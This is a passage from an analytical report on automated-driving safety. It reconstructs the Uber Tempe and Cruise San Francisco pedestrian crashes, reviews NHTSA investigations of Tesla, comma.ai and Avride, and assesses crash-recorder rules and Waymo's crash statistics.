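At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency for the first time. It then delayed its response for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after. The car had slowed somewhat before the alert, but only because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction.

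The sensors detected the woman early enough for the car to stop. The car was about 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, it could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. But each time the software changed her label, it discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road and started again with an object that seemed to be standing still or travelling along a lane.

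### The three constraints in Tempe

Uber restricted testing in Tempe to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph and weather without heavy rain or snow. The software could not be engaged off the mapped routes, but the operator had to judge the weather. None of these limits covered how people cross a road. The NTSB found that the software never classified the woman the car hit as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and that it was not designed to account for jaywalkers.

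According to the same report, however, the software could predict that someone would cross between junctions if it consistently labelled them as a pedestrian, because it could then use their observed movement. It did not otherwise predict crossings there. Its label for the woman kept changing, so it lacked the observations of her movement that could have made up for this.

Such crossings were foreseeable. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs told people not to cross. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

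Uber gave investigators the data from the whole 39-minute drive and a playback of what the sensors had detected, so they could see every change in the system's label for the pedestrian, which sensor it came from and how it altered her predicted path. Volvo's standard control modules stored only 8 to 15 seconds around the impact. Those data agreed with Uber's on the car's motion, but alone they would have shown little more than that the car failed to slow for a pedestrian. An investigator might reasonably have concluded that the sensors had missed her.

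The system made no comparable use of this information while driving. The label changed at least seven times in 4.4 seconds, which is the kind of "intermittent" error that Molloy and McDermid wanted analysts to look for. A run-time monitor could have slowed the vehicle in response to these changes. But it would have needed testing on ordinary drives, since labels may also change repeatedly when nothing is wrong.

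Three actuation gates kept the brakes from working. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

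After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. It would not brake hard merely to make an unavoidable impact less severe. Perversely, the software therefore did least when a person was certain to be hit. In hazard analysis terms, both gates produced the same unsafe control action, a withheld brake command.

Removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have saved her. The car was about 22 metres away when the delay began. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have reached her at roughly 18 mph. But because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate and would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Based on these rough figures, the less conspicuous limit on braking build-up seems to have mattered about as much as the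 delay.

The third gate deactivated Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. The brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. The NTSB accepted that Uber had reasons for the deactivation but found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

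Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was designed to handle pedestrians. The simulation is good evidence that an independent brake could have helped, but not that it would have prevented the collision 17 times in 20.

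Uber changed all three gates on braking before it resumed testing, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. It removed the delay before braking, allowed hard braking to lessen a crash, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 metres per second cubed. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on, and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed.

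Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. The software recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This confirms that the changes address the failure, though the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

### The operator and the company

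The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. An inward-facing camera recorded her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The Board found that she would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact if she had been attentive.

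The Board also found that three failings by Uber contributed to the crash: inadequate assessment of risk, ineffective supervision of operators, and too little protection against the inattention that develops when people watch a machine that usually works. It called them "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It could have used video to check on them but rarely did. The Board also attributed the crash partly to the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and to Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

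These findings are connected because the operator was part of the gate. Uber's one-second delay in braking depended on someone watching the road, and its procedures told operators to keep a foot hovering over the brake pedal. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. An attentive operator would not have needed an alert, since the pedestrian was visible. But Uber had made sustained human attention its main safeguard and had done little to check that operators were paying attention. After the crash, it put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

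A complete account of the crash must include both the operator's phone use and the reasons one distracted person was enough for a fatal crash. The phone use matters because the design depended on the operator looking up. The Board investigates to prevent further accidents and does not assign fault or legal liability.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned a report and filed it with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the part about Cruise's dealings with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash.

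The woman walked across the taxi's lane against the signal and stopped in front of a Nissan that a human was driving beside the taxi. The Nissan struck her first, at 21.7 mph and without braking. It carried her for 1.7 seconds before throwing her into the taxi's lane, and its driver fled.

The taxi had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would enter the taxi's path, not what might happen if they hit each other. When she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, the taxi was travelling at 18.4 mph. It sent a braking command about half a second later and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

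By then the software was largely no longer tracking her as a person. It braked because it detected occupied space ahead, but too late to prevent the impact. Braking for any occupied space, whatever the object, was better than Uber's treatment of unknown objects, and is an example of the kind of constraint a hazard analysis would favour.

After a collision, the response of Cruise's software depended on where the impact had occurred, which it estimated from the object's last tracked position. The car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar, which could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car, and the car moved again.

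After a frontal collision, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side collision, it was designed to stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic. It was already in that lane, but Cruise's map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat its position as a valid place to stop. The taxi set off again 0.05 seconds after stopping and dragged the woman beneath it about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her body made one of the wheels slip. The software classified the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds as a vehicle malfunction and stopped the taxi without ever detecting that she was underneath.

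A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and neither labelled nor tracked them. Better labelling alone would not have kept the taxi still, because the software treated every non-vehicle object as a possible person when it chose a response. The error that mattered was in its estimate of her position. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and Uber's system had also reported no such failure or fault in the Tempe crash.

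Pulling over is meant to bring a car to a "minimal risk condition." Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term describes a stable stop, which may not minimize risk. He argues that because the car had recently struck someone and then lost track of her, it should have needed at least a remote worker's approval before moving. That approval would act as a gate on pulling over, the car's fallback. Cruise recalled 950 driving systems for a software update that would have kept the car stationary in this crash.

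Koopman stresses that the taxi would not have hit the pedestrian if it had braked immediately when she landed in its lane. This is correct, but the command would have had to come at that very moment. His criticism that the software did not respond to earlier warning signs is more persuasive. The taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane on the crosswalk, because the software predicted that she would be gone in time.

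Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her would have been early enough. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, which left 2.1 seconds to respond. Exponent assumes that a human driver takes 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so its conclusion is reasonable for a human, but the taxi's software took only about half a second to respond once she was on the road in front of it.

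### What the regulators saw

Cruise had a 45-second, nine-camera video that showed the dragging. It was available at 2:14 a.m., less than five hours after the crash, but staff received no notice until 6:28. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees had been told of the dragging before the company met officials later that morning.

Cruise planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself". In its meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The city's transport, police and fire departments did see the whole video that afternoon, and asked about it.

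NHTSA received a copy of the video the same day, but Cruise's written reports to the agency one day and ten days after the crash left out the dragging, which appeared only in the 30-day report. The Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the second movement from another agency, got its copy of the video ten days after the meeting, and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The utilities regulator says it had no full account until 19 October. Cruise says it offered that agency the video on 3 October, but the agency's analyst swore that Cruise made no such offer. Journalists saw a version that ended before the taxi hit the woman.

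Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's poor leadership and "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The law firm had access to Cruise's staff and over 205,000 documents, so its timeline is detailed. Its conclusion about intent deserves more caution, because Cruise and General Motors were its clients and it did not interview the regulators.

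The case also shows that outside scrutiny depends on access to records as well as their quality. The taxi had recorded the dragging, but officials relied on Cruise to show them the recording. The public still has less information about this crash than about the one in Tempe, because Cruise redacted much of Exponent's analysis of the perception software as confidential business information.

### What a record must contain

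Each of the two reconstructions depended on several kinds of data. If any one kind had been missing, investigators would have had more than one plausible explanation.

| Data | What it allowed investigators to determine |
|---|---|
| Camera pictures and other raw sensor data | The woman's legs were in view while the taxi dragged her |
| Detected objects, with time, position, label and sensor | Uber's software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing her label |
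| Predicted paths | Each new label made her appear stationary or made her seem to be moving along a lane |
| Planned commands, and any gate that blocked them | Uber's software held back braking for one second |
| Speed, braking, steering and wheel motion | The taxi stopped only because of a wheel-speed mismatch |
| Software version and map | A mislabelled lane edge helped set the taxi moving |
| Video of the operator, and all alerts | Uber's operator was looking down, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact |

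All these data need a common clock, because the taxi's stop and restart, the decisive events, were 0.05 seconds apart. The record should also include detections that the software discarded for low confidence. Stored sensor data can partly replace a record of those detections if the manufacturer also keeps the exact software version, because engineers can then rerun the software on the data, as Uber did.

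The length of the record also matters. In Tempe, a record of the six seconds before impact would have covered every label the system assigned. In San Francisco, a record of the whole event would need to start 38 seconds before contact, when the taxi began tracking the woman, and run until 8.8 seconds after, when the taxi came to its final stop. She stepped into the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before contact.

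### Crash recorders and the 2026 rules

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. The American rule for these devices, Part 563, specifies what they must store but does not require cars to have one. In December 2024, NHTSA extended the required pre-crash record from 5 to 20 seconds and raised the rate from 2 to 10 readings a second. These data help investigators establish how the car moved, but they need not include the objects its sensors detected.

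UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep to their lane without constant supervision, requires a separate data storage system for automated driving. The system stores a time-stamped entry when, for example, the automation switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Investigators can use these entries to determine whether the person or the software was driving. In the Tempe crash, such a log would have shown that Uber's system was on, but not that it had classified a pedestrian as a vehicle.

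On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Two parallel texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, require manufacturers to have audited safety management and to monitor their vehicles in service. Each vehicle must also have a data storage system that keeps "safety-relevant data" available for oversight (UN News, 2026).

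The drafts covered much more than a logbook would. In February 2026, the working group on recorders approved definitions for "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' meeting summary, *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists wording on the subject that the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK had proposed. GlobalAutoRegs also records a later correction that made camera images mandatory for the 7 seconds before and the 7 seconds after a triggering event.

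The draft text therefore suggests that storing at least some perception outputs will be compulsory, along with the images needed to check them. The exact obligation is less certain because, as GlobalAutoRegs notes, the last revision before the vote changed the recording specifications again. A requirement to store detected objects would also not necessarily cover detections that the software discarded or the paths it predicted.

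| Recorder | Main contents | What it would have revealed in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking and similar data around a crash | The car barely slowed |
| Storage under UN Regulation 157 | Time-stamped events, such as activation and takeover requests | Uber's system was driving |
| Storage as drafted for the 2026 rules | Camera images for 7 seconds either side of a trigger, and detected objects | The woman was in view, and probably how the software had labelled her |

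If the impact triggers the recording, the 14 seconds of images would cover every label Uber's system assigned. In the San Francisco crash, the images would begin just after the woman entered the crosswalk and end 1.8 seconds before the taxi's final stop. They would show most of the dragging but miss the end, unless a later event triggered another recording.

Countries that apply UN regulations can approve vehicles under the new Regulation 185, but the United States does not belong to that system. It helped develop the global technical regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). NHTSA would still have to write the requirements into American rules before they bound manufacturers there.

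The rules on access to stored data are also incomplete. In May 2026, the working group was still planning guidance on what "readily accessible" means (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Given Cruise's experience, the guidance ought to let an authority read the data without relying on the manufacturer to select and present it. Niazi and colleagues' proposed record for public-sector systems raises the same issue for people who want to contest an agency's decision.

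### Mechanism and frequency

A detailed report on a single crash can establish how a system fails. The Tempe crash showed that a system that discards an object's earlier positions can miss a pedestrian's movement, and that a gate against false alarms can block necessary braking. Engineers elsewhere can check their own designs for the same defects.

A crash investigation cannot establish how often the mechanism it identifies operates. Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. If such injuries occur independently, one injury in five million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between one per 200 million miles and one per 900,000 miles. Investigators also choose cases because they ended badly, so they learn little about drives on which the same error did no harm.

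The same limit applies to measuring a gate's benefits. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Needless braking may have caused some of these, which would partly explain Uber's worry about false alarms. But the list does not identify those cases or show how many collisions the one-second delay prevented.

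Once engineers know the mechanism behind a crash, they can count how often it occurs in other drives. Uber could have searched the logs of its 50,000 drives along the Tempe route for pedestrians whose labels kept changing, including those the cars passed safely. The logs would have provided far more data than one crash for estimating how often the software lost a pedestrian's history.

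## Defect investigations and fleet statistics for driving systems

After a crash, a regulator has to find out whether other cars with the same software have the same fault. In a defect investigation, NHTSA groups similar crashes, demands the manufacturer's records and decides whether to press for a recall. Fleet statistics measure a whole fleet's crash rate per mile, whatever the cause of the crashes.

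### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 into about 2.4 million vehicles with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a car using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026, after the count reached nine crashes, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, of about 3.2 million vehicles. This stage typically precedes a potential recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

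FSD detects the road with cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) calls a degradation detection system. This run-time monitor should detect when the camera images are too poor to rely on and warn the driver in time to take over. It is therefore Tesla's way of enforcing a limit on sensing scope.

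In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA has also narrowed the alleged defect, which in 2024 was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. Under the new wording, a car whose cameras work badly in fog is not necessarily defective if it recognises the fog and warns its driver early enough.

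Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which is a modest result for a repair. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA believes the count of nine crashes among 3.2 million cars may be too low, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents. Even a complete count would not give a crash rate, because nobody has published how many miles FSD drives in fog or glare.

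### The July 2026 information request

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests. Several of them, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), are for the quantities an engineer would need to set a limit on sensing scope. Tesla must state the greatest distance at which its system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The highest safe speed follows from these distances. Tesla must also state which conditions the system cannot recognise.

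For conditions in which FSD hands over to the driver, NHTSA wants four time intervals:

- from the moment the obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection until the alert
- from the alert until disengagement

The agency also asks for the monitor's counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, its thresholds, and the number of training examples that contain fog, glare or dust. It asks about updates since April 2023 that reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they increased the number of missed detections, as a higher threshold usually would.

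In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. There may be a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore a warning that sounds too often. But a driver who is looking elsewhere will not notice a silent yellow message.

The list also includes fifteen public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, such as "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla has to say whether each is accurate. The statements matter for safety because a driver who believes that FSD can operate in all conditions has little reason to take over when fog appears.

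Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face penalties of up to $27,874 a day. NHTSA had announced no recall or closure by early December. On 5 December 2026, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated summary of public information, still described the investigation as continuing.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras and has demanded the tests and internal messages behind it. The document's contents are not public, and its title alone proves little about what Tesla understood.

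Musk argues for using cameras alone because sensors can contradict each other. If radar reports an obstacle and the camera does not, the software has to decide which to trust, and he considers this ambiguity more dangerous than relying on one sensor. 试驾备忘录 adds that Tesla developed its own high-precision radar, fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, and then abandoned it on the grounds that it made the combined signal noisier. Tesla relies instead on training its networks on data from a very large fleet. It also told investors in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting", a different way of processing the camera signal, eliminates the loss of performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

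A second kind of sensor can help because it fails under different conditions from the first. Radar waves pass through fog and dust that scatter visible light. Lidar supplies its own light and measures distance directly, although thick fog weakens it too. Lidar's cost used to be a drawback, but Chinese manufacturers now fit it to cars that sell for around 100,000 yuan.

Some people at Tesla apparently shared this view. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relaying a report by the news site Electrek, says engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras and that Musk overruled them. He later wrote privately that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no satisfactory radar existed.

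Musk is right that disagreement between sensors is a problem, because a car that brakes whenever either one detects something will brake too often. But disagreement also provides useful information. In fog, a radar echo with no matching camera detection is a good reason to slow down, and a car with only cameras never gets that warning. Removing radar also did not end false alarms, since some of Tesla's data linked the unexpected braking of 2021 and 2022 to the removal.

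This evidence does not show that radar would have prevented the nine crashes, because testing that would require replaying each one with radar data, which the cars did not record. Comparing Tesla with Waymo, whose driverless taxis carry cameras, radar and lidar, does not isolate the effect of radar because the two also differ in their maps, routes and whether anyone sits behind the wheel.

### Why a late alert does not limit sensing scope

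An alert does not change the car's motion until the driver acts. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary vehicle, and able to brake at 6 m/s², needs 33 metres to stop. The consultants who analysed the Cruise crash assumed that a driver takes 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, which adds 40 to 60 metres. The alert must therefore come 73 to 93 metres before the obstacle, or about 4 to 5 seconds before impact. If it comes one second before impact, a driver who brakes fully at once still hits the vehicle at about 46 km/h.

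Drivers may need longer to respond when a machine has been driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control when prompted in non-emergency conditions. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and those who had been reading took longer than those watching the system. People react faster when they see danger, so these times overstate how long a takeover would take in an emergency. The wide range matters more than the average, because an alert timed for the typical driver comes too late for slower ones. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep to their lane without constant supervision, normally allows drivers at least ten seconds to take over before the car starts to stop by itself.

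Drivers using FSD must watch the road at all times, so Tesla can argue with some force that they should see thick fog without an alert. The argument is weaker for glare, because the sun may blind a camera while a driver behind a visor sees reasonably well and doesn't realize that anything is wrong. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD.

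Fog can also hide the obstacle from the driver, so taking over promptly may not be enough. A working limit has to slow the car while visibility is still adequate, before any obstacle appears. Tesla may be moving toward such a limit, since according to 试驾备忘录 the version of FSD released in November 2026 adjusts speed control for bad weather. The ranges NHTSA requested would show whether it slows the car early enough.

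Warnings also come late in conditions other than glare and fog. In a separate investigation into traffic violations by FSD, NHTSA describes cars that appeared to change into an opposing lane with little notice to the driver.

### openpilot and stopped vehicles

Comma.ai sells a device that owners fit to an ordinary car. Its open-source software, openpilot, then steers and controls the speed. On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 30,000 of these devices after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the same lane. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that four of the crashes also injured 11 people.

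In February 2026, a Toyota in Louisiana hit an empty police car that stood in the left lane with its warning lights on, killing two passengers in the back of the Toyota. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that other programmers had modified, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). Investigators of such a crash first have to establish which software was driving, and a safety argument for openpilot does not cover a modified copy.

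comma.ai knew of the weakness and warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane may affect performance. It also says that openpilot deliberately limits how hard it can brake. That limit is an actuation gate against false alarms, much like Uber's in Tempe. It makes a needless stop less dangerous but leaves hard braking to the driver. Yet the company advertised software that could "drive for hours without intervention", which does little to prepare drivers for an emergency stop.

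### Avride's operators

Avride tests automated cars in Texas with a trained operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (May 2026) lists 16 crashes that happened while Avride's system was driving, all with an operator supervising. The cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped vehicles, or struck objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes caused damage and one alleged minor injury.

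Avride recalled the software of 223 cars in August. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company states that the system could make wrong sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence", and that operators sometimes had too little time to intervene. A monitor that flags only low confidence would have missed these errors.

The 16 crashes show that a person cannot serve as the gate for a manoeuvre that goes wrong faster than the person can react. The list leaves out every crash the operators prevented, so it does not show that they were useless. Avride's records of near misses and operator takeovers would be better evidence of whether the operators helped.

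Avride's main repair was a software gate that blocks a lane change when it detects a possible conflict. The company finished installing it in April, before NHTSA opened the investigation, and later added a collision warning for operators. The Autopian quotes Avride as saying it had dealt with the causes of each incident up to March. But the recall covers only sideways manoeuvres, not the failures to slow for vehicles ahead.

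### Smart Summon in the snow

Tesla's Smart Summon lets an owner move an empty car through a car park by phone. NHTSA counted 159 incidents among almost 2.6 million vehicles, including 97 crashes, but no injuries. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) reports that the cars mostly hit gates, parked cars and short posts. The agency closed its investigation in April 2026.

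In two of the crashes, snow covered the front cameras and the software did not detect the blockage. The users could see the obscured picture on their phones but did not stop the cars. The fault resembles the one in the FSD investigation, where the car also failed to detect that its cameras were of little use. The consequences of these two crashes were minor because the cars were moving slowly.

Tesla released six updates during the investigation. Four improved the detection of blocked cameras, and another added detections from a separate neural network. NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and mild, and said that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists. The closure is therefore weak evidence that the updates work.

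### Waymo and the closed freeway

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted.

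A closure limits where vehicles may drive, even if the lane is physically clear. Workers on foot rely on traffic staying out, so the danger was real even though nobody was hurt.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo nonetheless reports a low rate of injury crashes, 0.67 per million miles over 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It estimates the rate for human drivers at 3.77, which gives the 82% reduction that Fortune reports.

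The human figure comes from police records for ordinary passenger vehicles in the cities where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, and raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

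Chance is unlikely to explain the difference either. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 182 crashes, which puts the true rate between roughly 0.58 and 0.78 per million miles. Waymo's cars would be no safer than people only if the human estimate were more than five times too high.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study, reached a similar conclusion. The researchers removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. They had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

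Waymo's own analysis gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, whereas the IIHS figure also includes milder crashes. But Waymo's estimate for human drivers in San Francisco, 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, is also more than three times its estimate for Phoenix. A result for one city depends heavily on how researchers build the comparison group.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) raises two other objections to the IIHS comparison. Waymo did not drive on freeways during the study, and its cars often travel empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them in the human figure probably makes Waymo look worse. Empty seats lower the injury count, but they cannot explain why Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in about 7 crashes when 93 would be expected at the human rate.

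Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that Waymo's total mileage is tiny, equal to about 0.004% of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove in 2023, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev. The objection is irrelevant for injury crashes, because precision depends on the number of crashes rather than the fraction of national traffic, but it is much stronger for deaths.

IIHS is most concerned about the data. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for its competitors. The researchers also had to review each crash by hand to decide whether it was serious enough to count, which will become impractical as fleets grow.

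### How many miles without a death

If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is below λ, that chance must be at most 5%, which gives

m ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Road crashes killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the death rate is about 1.2 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is lower, a fleet would need to drive about 244 million miles without a death. Each death would raise the required mileage.

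| Deaths in the fleet's crashes | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 244 million |
| 1 | 387 million |
| 2 | 513 million |

A fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by completing 244 million miles without a death.

Waymo's total is now slightly above the first threshold, but its comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not give the separate count of deaths that the test requires. The combined measure is more useful at this stage. Waymo reports about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The national death rate is also a crude standard for Waymo, since it includes country roads and motorways where its cars have driven little or not at all.

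### Software updates and the count

The calculation assumes that one system drove all the miles. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, and the software has changed many times since. Avride released three relevant updates in under three months.

Suppose a fleet drives 244 million miles without a death on ten successive software versions, each covering a tenth of the distance. If the latest version were five times as deadly as a human driver, it would still have a 22% chance of causing no death in its 24 million miles, and the fleet's total would look just as good. Counting only the latest version's miles avoids this error, but the count then returns to zero with every update. A fleet that drives 20 million miles a month would need about a year without updates to reach 244 million miles.

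Developers can justify pooling miles across software versions if they show that an update makes nothing important worse. They can run the old and new versions on the same recorded drives and examine every difference, as Uber did with the data from its crash. Tesla tracks "regressions" in its internal documents, and NHTSA has asked the company to define the term. Replaying recorded drives cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

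### Safe fleets with a faulty constraint

A fleet can have an excellent overall record even if one of its constraints fails in rare conditions, because those conditions account for few of its miles. Suppose 1% of a fleet's miles are in fog, where it has 7.5 injury crashes per million miles, twice Waymo's estimate for human drivers. If its rate elsewhere is 0.60, its overall rate is 0.67, which is 82% below the human estimate. Lowering the fog rate to 0.60 would increase that reduction only to 84%.

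One safeguard can also hide the failure of another. If a camera network misses a pedestrian but lidar detects her, the crash count does not change, and the network's defect stays in the fleet, where it can cause a crash once fog or dirt disables the lidar. A monitor that never raises an alarm also has no effect on the crash count if the fleet rarely meets the conditions it should recognise.

Waymo's comparison, for example, omits the cars that drove into the construction zone on a closed freeway, because it excludes freeways and counts only crashes. To learn whether the limit works, Waymo would have to count how many closures its cars approached and how many they entered.

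## Court rulings and audits of systems that identify people

For systems that identify people, the scope of sensing depends largely on permission, as it does when a driverless car must stay off a closed freeway. Much of the evidence therefore comes from courts and public auditors.

### Breaches of rights as unsafe control actions

Niazi and colleagues keep the structure of STPA but define the hazardous state as a breach of a legal guarantee, such as privacy, equal treatment or fair procedure. They analyse commands such as sending a traveller to secondary screening or sending police to stop someone.

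They write Cᵣ(xₜ) for the rights constraints that must hold in state xₜ. A command uₜ is unsafe if the system issues it while any relevant constraint is unmet. In their main example, the system sends a person to secondary screening or to the police because of a match or a score, and at least one of these conditions holds:

- Nobody has bounded the uncertainty of the match, or the evidence has degraded.
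- No legal rule limits who may be on the watchlist or where the system may look.
- The person has no way to challenge the decision when it takes effect.

The court rulings require an action to have a lawful basis, to be necessary and proportionate, and to be open to review. They don't turn legal tests such as probable cause into a single number for all cases.

This formal condition covers only commands the system issues. Failing to issue a command can also harm someone, for example when a camera does not report a missing child who is on the watchlist.

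### The gate algorithm

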